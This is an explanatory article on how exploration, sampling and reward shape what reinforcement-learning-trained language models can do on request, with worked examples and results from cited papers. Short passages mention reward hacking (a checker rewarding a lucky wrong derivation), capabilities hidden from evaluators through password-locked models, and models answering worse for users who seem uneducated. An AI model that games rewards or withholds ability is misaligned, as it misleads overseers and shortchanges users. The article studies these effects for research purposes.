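# How exploration and reward determine what a trained AI agent can do on request

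## What it means for an agent to have an action available on demand

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) contrasts this method with supervised learning, in which the learner works from explicit demonstrations. Reinforcement learning has long had close ties with the study of animal learning. Developers now also use it to improve the mathematics and programming of text-generating programs called large language models.

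After training, an agent performs some actions whenever a user asks for them, some only by luck, and many never. An action is available on demand when the agent performs it with high probability in response to an ordinary request. A model that often writes proofs unprompted but not when asked does not have proof-writing available on demand. Neither does a model that, when asked, produces a good proof in only one of fifty attempts.

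### A model learning to solve equations

Suppose a language model is asked to solve 3(x + 4) = 2x + 19, whose solution is x = 7. The model writes its answer in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The policy is the rule that assigns the probabilities. Jensen writes it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes it by adjusting the network's weights, a very large set of numbers.

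A rollout (Jensen's word is trajectory) is one complete attempt at the equation, from the first token to the final answer. Most of it may be the reasoning trace, the working that the model writes before it answers. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In general, the product also includes the probability of the world's response to each action, which matters for a robot or a model that browses the web. Because the model draws its tokens at random, two rollouts on the same equation can differ. One expands the bracket to 3x + 12 and arrives at 7, while another mistakenly writes 3x + 4 and arrives at 15.

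For the reward, a short program compares the final answer with 7 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J(π) = Σ P(τ) × R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts τ, P(τ) is the probability of a rollout under the policy π, and R(τ) is its reward. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, J is simply the probability that one attempt gives the right answer. The checking program looks at nothing else. A rollout that reaches 7 through two mistakes that cancel earns as much as a sound derivation. When an agent earns reward in a way that the designers did not intend, researchers speak of reward hacking.

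The base model, meaning the model before this training, has usually learned from a great deal of text, including worked equations, so it may already get the answer right in some fraction of its rollouts. On-policy learning uses only rollouts that the current policy produced, so if none of the model's attempts at the equation is correct, every reward is 0 and the training has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Off-policy methods can also use experience from another policy, which for the equation could mean solutions from a teacher or a stronger model. Jensen points out that animals do something similar when they learn by observing other individuals.

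### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Whether the base model "can" solve such equations depends partly on what "can" means. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offered informal definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* and said they knew of no rigorous ones. By their definition, a model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. Solving one equation is therefore not enough. The set would have to include equations with brackets on both sides, negative coefficients, fractional solutions and so on. The prompt also matters a lot, since the same network may fail when given only the equation but succeed when told to write out each step.

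Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. For solving equations, "show your working" is clearly reasonable, and a prompt that contains the solution clearly isn't. Three worked equations of the same type are harder to classify. They might remind the model of a procedure it had already learned or teach it the procedure on the spot, and the definition doesn't give us a way to tell which.

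A capability is hidden from someone if the model has it but that person does not know which prompt brings it out. The same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor and familiar to the developer, even if nobody concealed it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write that way would have underrated those models.

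One good prompt is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but proving that it lacks one would require searching through every reasonable prompt. The definition deliberately excludes anything that only further training would bring out. It fits the risk from a user who can only send prompts, but it fits less well when someone has the weights and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If an hour of fine-tuning would make the model solve these equations perfectly, the model does not yet have the capability under this definition, but the distinction matters little to someone who has the weights. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean any method of drawing out a model's best performance, from better prompts to fine-tuning. The password-locked models in the paper's title are used to test these methods.

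### One success in a thousand attempts

If a model given an ordinary request to solve an equation reaches the right answer in one rollout out of a thousand, it may have guessed, or it may have used a valid derivation whose first step the policy rarely picks. A program that can't do algebra and answers with a random whole number between −500 and 499 would succeed about as often on equations whose solutions are whole numbers in that range. An evaluator can look for the difference by checking whether the model's answer changes correctly when the coefficients change and stays the same when the question is reworded. The difference matters for training because rewarding a derivation strengthens a method that works on other equations, while rewarding a guess strengthens little more than the tendency to give that particular answer.

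Researchers disagree about whether to call a model capable of a task if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, classify problems by the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Below about 0.023, a problem belongs to what they call the null set, and the model counts as incapable of solving it. Problems at 0.125 or above are feasible, and those in between are transitional. The lower figure comes from the statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than about 3/128. The upper figure is the rate at which eight attempts yield one success on average. Under this scheme, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is incapable. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer on a single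 attempt, from capability, which requires only that the model can generate a correct answer among its responses. Its threshold for capability is typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, so the same model could be right at the threshold.

The choice of threshold does not matter to a user who wants one answer to one equation, since the model is useless either way, but it can matter for training. If the developer draws eight rollouts on each of 1,000 equations, a success rate of one in a thousand gives about eight correct rollouts, each of which earns reward. At the same success rate, an evaluator who makes 128 attempts will see no successes about 88 per cent of the time. A problem can therefore look impossible in a test and still produce correct rollouts that reinforcement learning can use.

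An average score can hide the difference between a model that performs an action reliably and one that performs it only sometimes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example with ten task instances and four attempts at each. One model solves six instances on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine instances at least once, but none on all four attempts. Both would score 60 per cent if the second model succeeded on 24 of its 40 attempts, but a user could rely only on the first model, and only for the six instances it always solves.

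Some actions do not appear in any test until the model has had more training. Wang and colleagues show how training can make such an action available without teaching the model any new kind of step. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is well inside the null set. Training that raises the probability for each step to 0.7 raises the probability of solving the problem to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, which is feasible by their standard. They tested the idea on invented algebraic systems, training models only on single operations and then giving them problems of two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps fairly closely, with correlations between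 0.69 and 0.96.

Even so, a success rate of 0.168 is about one in six, and few users would call that available on demand. To solve the five-step problem 95 per cent of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99 per cent of the time, unless it can notice and fix its mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether a change like this adds an ability or makes an existing one reliable, and much of the argument depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

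### Skinner's account of voluntary behaviour

Psychologists had asked a related question about people and animals, namely which of their behaviours are under their control. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner answered it without appealing to a will or an inner self. He separated reflexes, which a stimulus triggers, from operant behaviour, whose frequency depends on its past consequences. On this account, voluntary behaviour is operant, meaning that reward and punishment can change it. A man paid to whistle will whistle more, but Skinner argued that feeding him every time he blushes will not teach him to blush at will. A habit such as smoking, which people find very hard to stop, counts as voluntary if a large enough reward or threat would stop it, even if none has yet.

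Voluntary behaviour still has causes. Skinner observed in *About Behaviorism* that the causes of operant behaviour are just harder to spot than the pepper that makes someone sneeze. Similarly, he held that asking whether someone can turn a handspring means asking whether there are circumstances in which he will. Greenblatt and colleagues define possession in much the same way, with prompts in place of circumstances.

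This account defines voluntary behaviour as whatever can be changed by operant conditioning, the technique of changing behaviour through its consequences. The definition would be circular if operant conditioning were in turn defined as the kind that works on voluntary behaviour, which is how it is often described. Defining the technique by its procedure avoids this. In operant conditioning, the experimenter delivers a reward or punishment in response to what the animal does. In classical conditioning, as with Pavlov's dogs and the bell, the food comes whatever the animal does. Experiments can then show whether a given behaviour changes under the operant procedure. Skinner defended his notion of a reinforcer in much the same way. Classifying food as reinforcing because behaviour that produces it becomes more frequent is not circular, but then explaining the increase by saying that food is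 reinforcing would be.

Another difficulty is that an agent may earn a reward indirectly. A person cannot raise their pulse at will but can run up a flight of stairs, so an experimenter who rewards a fast pulse might only be rewarding exercise. Likewise, rewarding the equation-solving model for right answers may strengthen its algebra or some shortcut. The experiment shows that the reward changed the score, but researchers have to look more closely to find out which behaviour it changed.

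With these repairs, the idea gives a workable test for artificial agents. A developer can copy the policy, reward a behaviour whenever it occurs, and compare its frequency before and after, without deciding whether the agent has a will. However, the test measures only whether a behaviour can be trained, which is a weaker condition than being available on demand. It also rules out very little in a language model, because training adjusts the policy that produces every token, so almost anything the model sometimes writes can be reinforced. The closest equivalent of a blush would be some feature outside the network, such as the speed of the hardware. In practice, the more serious limit is that a behaviour must occur before it can be rewarded.

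### From first occurrence to measurement

An on-policy agent must produce an action at least once before reward can reinforce it. Exploration is whatever makes an agent try behaviours other than those it already favours. Greenblatt and colleagues list a failure to explore good behaviours among the reasons why reinforcement learning may not draw out an ability that a model has. In Jensen's example, a simulated agent moves around a grid, losing 100 points if it walks off a cliff and gaining 50 if it reaches the goal. Late in training, the agent estimated the values of the squares around its usual route well, but it had not learned the values of distant squares that it rarely or never visited.

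The action must then earn a reward. Suppose the model solves the equation correctly but writes its answer as 14/2, and the checking program accepts only 7. The rollout scores 0, and training treats it as a mistake. If a good method always ends this way, training will not make it more frequent, however often the model uses it.

When reward makes some behaviours more likely, it also makes others less likely, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one. The model could solve the equation by expanding the bracket or by writing y for x + 4, which turns the equation into 3y = 2y + 11 and gives y = 11. It may still use both methods after training. But if expansion happens to succeed more often at the start, training may make substitution very rare before it has received much reward. Substitution will then have dropped out of the model's repertoire, the set of behaviours that it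 produces with more than negligible probability under some ordinary request, and the model will lack it on harder equations where expansion is hopeless.

An action that survives must also become tied to a request. The policy assigns probabilities to the next token based on the text so far, so training on prompts that begin "Solve for x" raises the probability of good algebra after similar prompts. It may or may not do the same when a user describes two ticket prices in words and never mentions an equation. A model can also learn to solve every equation it sees, including one the user only wanted copied out, and then the user can't control when it does so.

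Finally, someone has to find out that the model can take the action, and how reliably. An evaluator who uses an unlucky prompt or too few attempts may conclude that the model cannot solve such equations, and people who rely on that evaluator will not ask the model to solve them. Although the capability exists in the weights, it is as unavailable to them as one that training never produced. An evaluator who publishes only the best of a thousand rollouts overstates the model's reliability, and users who ask for the same result will usually not get it.

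## How a behaviour comes to be tried for the first time

On-policy training cannot reward a behaviour that the policy never produces, so something other than reward has to cause it the first time. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, point out that common algorithms make no progress when almost every sampled response earns 0. One of these is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard way to train language models. It samples a group of responses to each question and scores each one relative to the others, so when they all fail, they get the same score and none is reinforced over the rest.

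### The chance of a first success

Suppose a behaviour has probability p in each attempt, and the developer draws G independent attempts. All of them miss with probability (1 − p)^G, so the behaviour appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G.

At p = 0.001 and G = 8, only about 0.8 per cent of groups contain anything to reward.

| Probability per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
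|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.00001 | 0.008% | 0.06% | 1.0% |

When G × p is small, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is close to G × p, so eight times as many attempts give almost eight times the chance. With the earlier eight attempts at each of 1,000 equations, even a behaviour with probability 0.00001 would appear about once in twelve passes through the set, a wait that a patient developer could still accept. But if a method depends on ten unlikely choices in a row, each with probability 0.1, its overall probability is one in ten billion, and the developer would wait more than a million passes to see it once.

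The formula assumes that p is the same in every attempt, but p can differ greatly between questions, and an average over many questions may not show this. If a model always solves one of a hundred questions and never solves the other ninety-nine, its average success rate is 0.01, but extra attempts at those ninety-nine will all fail. The value of p also changes during training, because rewards on some questions change the policy that answers all the others.

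Developers can divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems or make more attempts at fewer problems. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. One version made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems and another made 64 attempts at each of 128, so both made 8,192 attempts per training step. The version that made 64 attempts per problem ended up more accurate on three tests. It scored 67.1 per cent against 63.2 on AIME 2024, an American school competition, 60.5 against 54.3 on AIME 2025, and 39.8 against 36.1 on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems.

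At a given p, 8,192 attempts yield the same expected number of successes however the developer divides them, so the formula alone does not predict this result. The algorithm may explain part of it. Wu and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model using groups with mixed rewards. A problem with p = 0.01 is solved at least once in 47 per cent of groups of 64 but in only 15 per cent of groups of 16, so hard problems contribute to updates more often when the groups are large.

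### What earlier training made likely

A robot can stumble on a new behaviour because of noise in its environment, for example when its gripper slips and the block lands somewhere useful. A language model answering a question has no such noise in its environment. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness is in the policy. The starting value of p therefore depends on what the model learned from its pretraining text and any later fine-tuning.

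A pretrained model can already solve many problems before any reinforcement learning. The model that Wu and colleagues used solved 68.6 per cent of the olympiad problems at least once in 64 attempts, but produced no correct rollout for almost 1,400 others. Some of those failures were caused by the checking program, which cannot reliably assess proofs and rejects some sound ones. On tasks less like ordinary text, a pretrained model may have no success at all. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve Sudoku puzzles, and it started with a success rate of 0.0.

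Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can also change how widely it explores later, even when the fine-tuning barely changes its score at the time. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 recorded sessions of an agent typing commands into a computer terminal and receiving replies. They trained one version in the usual way, to reproduce only the commands, and a second to predict the replies as well. They then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning (GRPO) and tested them on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

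The version of an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict replies solved 27.0 per cent of tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23.6 per cent for the other version. It did slightly worse on a single attempt, at 11.0 per cent compared with 12.3. Its policy kept more entropy, meaning it spread its probability more widely, especially over the arguments, options and file paths that complete a command. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the gap at 16 attempts is three tasks (24 compared with 21) and each percentage has a standard error of more than one point. A smaller model showed an advantage at every number of attempts, but it was only 1.1 points at 16 attempts.

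### Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to make a model try something else, because it doesn't require changing the weights. At temperature T, the sampling software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values shift probability towards unlikely tokens.

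If the first token of a derivation has probability 0.001 and its only alternative has 0.999, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 increases the rare token's probability to just under 0.01. The chance of seeing it at least once in eight attempts rises from 0.8 to 7.7 per cent. But the higher temperature also applies to everything the model writes afterwards. If the derivation needs 300 more tokens, and the right one has probability 0.999 each time at T = 1, the model completes a derivation it has started 74 per cent of the time at T = 1 and about 5 per cent of the time at T = 1.5. The probability of both starting and finishing therefore falls from about 0.00074 to 0.00050. In real text a model can often recover from an odd word, but a higher temperature still adds variety everywhere, including where only one token is correct.

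Zhang and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature would give their command-only model the variety it lacked. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.64 matched the other model's entropy, but success rates moved by at most 0.7 points at any number of attempts, and the model solved no additional tasks. This is little evidence about larger increases, but it suggests that two policies can be equally random overall while differing in which alternatives they might still try.

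### Rewarding novelty

A developer can also reward the agent for doing something unusual. Much of this work began with games and simulated robots, where the agent starts with no knowledge and may have to act for a long time before receiving any reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. The deep reinforcement learning agent that DeepMind described in 2015 played many Atari games well but scored zero on this one. Researchers responded with exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching situations that the agent has rarely visited or cannot yet predict.

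Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, each stored as a coarse, shrunken picture of the screen. It picks one, returns to it by restoring the saved game, explores at random from there, and adds anything new to the archive. Suppose a route has ten stretches and random play crosses each with probability 0.01. A complete run from the start would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. With saved progress, each stretch would take about 100 attempts, so the whole route would take about 1,000. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points. The method works only if the program can save and restore the game world and the coarse picture keeps the details that matter.

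Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents without giving them a task in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). Their agent receives a random label at the start of each run, and a second network predicts the label from the situations the agent visits. The agent earns reward when the prediction is right, so it learns to behave in a recognisably different way for each label. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump without any reward for either. However, the method doesn't reward useful differences more than useless ones, so an agent could earn as much reward by lying down in eight distinct positions as by walking in eight different ways.

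Animal trainers had tried something similar decades earlier. *The Creative Porpoise* (Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly, 1969) describes work with two rough-toothed dolphins. Kuczaj and Eskelinen explain that the trainers rewarded only behaviours the dolphins had not performed in previous sessions. According to *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014), one dolphin began to innovate spontaneously, and training then reproduced this in the other. *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* (Holth, 2012) argues that the original report leaves it questionable whether the reward acted on novelty itself. Animals also tend to vary their behaviour when a familiar reward stops, so withholding fish for old tricks might have produced new ones anyway. In a later study, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, trainers rewarded twelve bottlenose dolphins for responding to a hand gesture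 with different behaviours of their own choosing, and several of the dolphins invented new ones.

For a language model, the developer first has to decide what counts as new. Counting past responses is little use, because almost every long response is unique, if only in its wording. Tuyls and colleagues instead compare responses by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. They average these over all the tokens of a response and compress the result to 512 numbers, called h. The bonus for a response is

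b = hᵀM⁻¹h, with M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the responses in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. The matrix M records which directions the group already covers, and dividing by it shrinks the bonus for responses that point the same way as many others.

Suppose a group has eight responses, h has only two numbers, and λ = 1. Seven responses take the same approach and have h = (1, 0), while the eighth has h = (0, 1). M then has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each of the seven earns a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth earns 1/2. The developer multiplies the bonus by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary reward, so the agent can still learn from differences in reward even if all eight answers are wrong.

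Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training the model further. They drew a large pool of responses, used the bonus to choose a varied few, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method improved on random choice by more than 50 per cent on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks. This reduces the number of responses to check, but it cannot find a correct answer that the pool lacks. In a preliminary test, they used the bonus to alter token probabilities as the model wrote. On the 200 hardest MATH problems that were still solvable, this found fewer solutions than ordinary sampling with few attempts, and more only after 500 to 650.

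They then added the bonus to GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, the resulting model did as well in 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did in 256. When given many attempts, the plain GRPO model did worse than the original model, while the model trained with the bonus did as well or better. Its responses were also less probable under the original model, but that alone would be weak evidence of progress, since nonsense is also improbable.

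A bonus in training can still only reward responses the model has sampled. It helps by making slightly unusual responses more common, which may later lead the model to more unusual ones. Its usefulness also depends on how well the hidden states capture real differences in approach. In the selection tests, weak models such as a half-billion-parameter Qwen gained nothing or did worse. The method also didn't help with responses sampled at temperature 1.5, probably because incoherent text can look novel. The measure keeps no record of earlier rounds, so an old behaviour earns a bonus again whenever it is rare in the current group.

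### Learning from demonstrations

A developer can show the model examples of a rare behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning on a demonstration raises the probability of each token in it, which can raise the chance that the model tries the behaviour from almost zero to a useful level before reinforcement learning begins. The demonstrations have to come from a person or program that can already perform the task.

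Wang, Ma and colleagues trained small neural networks to play games, then taught a language model to imitate them. The small networks choose among a handful of moves, so they run far faster than a language model that generates text one token at a time, and can do much more trial and error. The researchers converted the networks' games into written dialogues, leaving the space for reasoning blank, and fine-tuned the language model on them. This raised its success rate on Sudoku from 0.0 to 0.29, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.97. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, fine-tuning alone raised the success rate from 0.0 to 0.45 on boards with two boxes.

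The approach suits tasks with a fast simulator and a short list of moves, and it is hard to see how a small network could find a mathematical proof by exploring. For mathematics, Wu and colleagues tried fine-tuning their model directly on human solutions. It performed substantially worse than a model trained on its own guided solutions, both before and after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a mismatch between human reasoning and the model's. Published solutions tend to leave out steps that the model would need to write down. A Sudoku move has no such gaps, which may be why the small networks gave better demonstrations.

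### Hints and partial solutions

Wu and colleagues instead used the human solution as a hint. They showed the model the problem and the first 80 per cent of the solution's sentences, omitting the end because the answer usually appears there. They prompted the model to derive its own solution but allowed it to follow the ideas in the hint. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of its correct attempts with and without the hint, using only problems that it had originally got right less than a quarter of the time. The model therefore learned from text it had written itself, though some of the ideas came from the human solutions.

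In 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 70.8 per cent of the olympiad problems with hints and 68.6 per cent without. It solved 5.85 per cent only with a hint and 3.61 per cent only without one. Wu and colleagues take the 5.85 per cent as a sign that hints can lead the model to reasoning it could not otherwise reach, but chance must account for some of it. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a 47 per cent chance of being solved in 64, so two identical runs would disagree about it half the time. The net gain of 2.2 percentage points, or about 100 problems, is a safer measure of what the hints contributed. About a quarter of the problems remained unsolved under either condition, partly because the model could not use advanced solutions and partly because of the checking program.

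The benefit of learning from hints had shrunk further by the end of reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts per problem in training, the model that had learned from hints scored 70.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 67.1 per cent for the model that had not. This 2.9-point gain is less than one question, since AIME 2024 has only 30. The gains were 1.1 points on AIME 2025 and 0.5 on BeyondAIME. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 64 made a larger difference on all three tests.

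Hints can also be used during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues describe methods that add partial solutions to hard questions, and others that start a rollout from the opening of an expert's solution when the model's own attempts fail. Either can produce some successes in a group of attempts that would otherwise all fail. The developer then has to make sure that the model can succeed without the help, since a model that solves equations only when given the first three lines cannot solve them on request.

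### Starting with easier tasks

A developer with no solutions to show the agent may still have easier versions of the task. Training on these first can raise the probability of solving the hard one if the two share steps. With a success rate of 0.3 per step, an agent solves the five-step problem described earlier at least once in only about 2 per cent of groups of eight attempts, compared with 94 per cent for a one-step problem. If practice on one-step problems raises the rate per step to 0.7, then 77 per cent of groups on the five-step problem contain a solution, and reinforcement learning can work on it directly.

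Yang and colleagues count this approach, called curriculum learning, as a form of exploration for language models. Salimans and Chen gave an example of it in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). They started their agent near the end of a recorded human game, only a few correct moves away from the next reward. Once it could match the human score from there, they moved the starting point back a little, and repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. The recording supplied the starting points, and the agent found its own moves from each one. It eventually scored 74,500 points.

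Training on easier tasks doesn't prepare a model for harder ones if the easier tasks reward a method that doesn't carry over. A model could learn to solve easy equations by trying small whole numbers, which would earn full marks until the first equation with a fractional solution. Easier tasks also don't help enough when the hard task needs a step that none of them contain. Practice at expanding brackets will make a model more likely to solve longer linear equations, but it won't lead the model to complete the square.

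### Training agents to explore

An agent that acts over many steps may also need to explore after training, to find out where things are or how a tool works. Ordinary training on tasks can make it worse at exploring. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into three text-based simulations, of household chores, science experiments and crafting, with no task except to find out as much as possible in up to 100 steps. They listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover and measured the share that each agent found.

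Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent before training and 18.8 per cent after GRPO training on tasks alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. Some of this decline came from stopping early. In the science simulation, Qwen2.5-7B used about 7 of its 100 steps after training, down from 63 before. Stopping early is sensible for an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks, but the agents were also narrow and repetitive when given a task. In failed runs, 63.4 per cent of the task-trained agent's actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error.

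Ye and colleagues addressed this problem by rewarding exploration directly. For every five ordinary task rollouts, they included one exploration rollout, which was rewarded by the share of listed items the agent found. Repeats in failed runs fell to 24.9 per cent, and the error recovery rate rose to 20.1 per cent. Average task success for Qwen3-4B rose from 73.9 per cent with task-only training to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent when the agent could explore and write a summary before receiving its task. The same chance to explore slightly lowered the task-only agent's success rate, to 73.5 per cent. Training on exploration alone gave a success rate of only 48.7 per cent, so it did not replace practice at the tasks.

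The method needs a list of things worth finding, which is easy to extract from a simulation but much harder to write for the open web. When either trained explorer took only ten steps, the information it gathered made a separate agent worse at its task. Not all models share the weakness, since Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, found 89.5 per cent of the items without this training.

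*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, a method that gives an agent up to three attempts at the same task from the same starting point. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read its reflections and earlier attempts during the next try. Success also earns credit for earlier attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further back. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds with a reward of 1, the second attempt earns 0.6 and the first 0.36, ignoring any discount within an attempt. The agent can therefore be rewarded for a failed attempt that reveals something useful for a later one.

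The researchers compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen3-4B, and gave each the same number of rollouts per update. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for tasks with many steps. The tests included Sokoban, Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated online store.

| Task | Method | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
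| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The agent trained with GiGPO won 52 per cent of Minesweeper games on the first attempt but only 55 per cent within three. If every board were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have won 89 per cent within three, so it must have lost repeatedly on the same boards. It won about 6 per cent of the games it had lost at first in the next two attempts, compared with 54 per cent for LaMer. Some of that difference may simply be due to memory, since an agent that restarts the same board can avoid the mine it has just hit. But Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's agents followed a wider variety of action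 sequences than agents from ordinary training. The base model's sequences were even more varied, but without training it solved at most 13 per cent of the tasks in any of these three tests, even with three attempts.

The skill carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. On two kinds of chore left out of training in the household simulation, LaMer succeeded 81.0 and 50.2 per cent of the time, against 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another. The approach also assumes that a failed attempt does little harm and that the agent can start again. The agent from ordinary training did better on the first attempt in both Webshop and Minesweeper, so it would have been the better choice for someone who needed a purchase to be right the first time.

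## How reward changes the odds and why early successes crowd out alternatives

How much a reward raises the odds of a behaviour depends partly on how common the behaviour already was. If two methods earn the same reward, the one that was more common at first can therefore become even more common, until the other has almost disappeared.

### The policy-gradient update

In the earlier equation-solving example, we can treat each whole method as a single action. The model expands the bracket in 30 per cent of its attempts (action A) and substitutes y for x + 4 in 3 per cent (action B). Both methods always give the right answer and earn a reward of 1. The remaining 67 per cent of attempts fail and earn 0.

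Each action a has a score θ(a), which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. A language model chooses its next token in the same way, with the network computing the scores. Training raises the average reward, r̄ = Σ π(a) r(a), by moving each score in proportion to its effect on r̄. Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by the reward it affects and adding them up gives

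∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a)) r(a) − Σ π(a)π(b) r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − r̄),

where the sum in the middle leaves out a itself. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the update in this form. The difference r(a) − r̄ is the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it does than the policy's average.

In the example, r̄ is 0.33, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.67. A's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.201 and B's at 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.020. A's score rises ten times as fast because the model uses A ten times as often, while a single success with either method raises that method's score by about the same amount.

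The gap then widens because A is rewarded more often as it becomes more common. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, and all failures count as one action, both methods at first become more common as failures become rarer. B peaks at about 3.4 per cent of attempts, when A has reached about half. After that, A grows partly at B's expense, even though B always gives the right answer. When the model solves 99 per cent of its attempts, A accounts for 98.2 per cent and B for 0.8 per cent, and the ratio of A to B has risen from 10:1 to 128:1.

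A different update, the natural gradient, avoids this on average. It measures a step by how much the policy changes rather than how much the scores change. Mei and colleagues show that the expected update adds each action's reward, times a step size, to its score. A and B gain equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 10 to 1. At 99 per cent success, A would have a probability of 90 per cent and B 9 per cent.

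A real language model produces every token with the same weights and has no separate score for each method, so rewarding expansion may also strengthen substitution where the two share steps, such as collecting the terms in x. The tenfold difference is exact for the simple policy but only a guide to what happens in a large network.

### Group-relative advantages

A developer cannot compute r̄ exactly and has to estimate it from rollouts. GRPO estimates it separately for each question, from the group of responses that it samples, and gives each response the advantage

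A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
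| 8 | 0 | – |

When every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero, just as when every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. The standard deviation of the rewards is also zero, so a program has to avoid dividing by it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, removed these groups from training.

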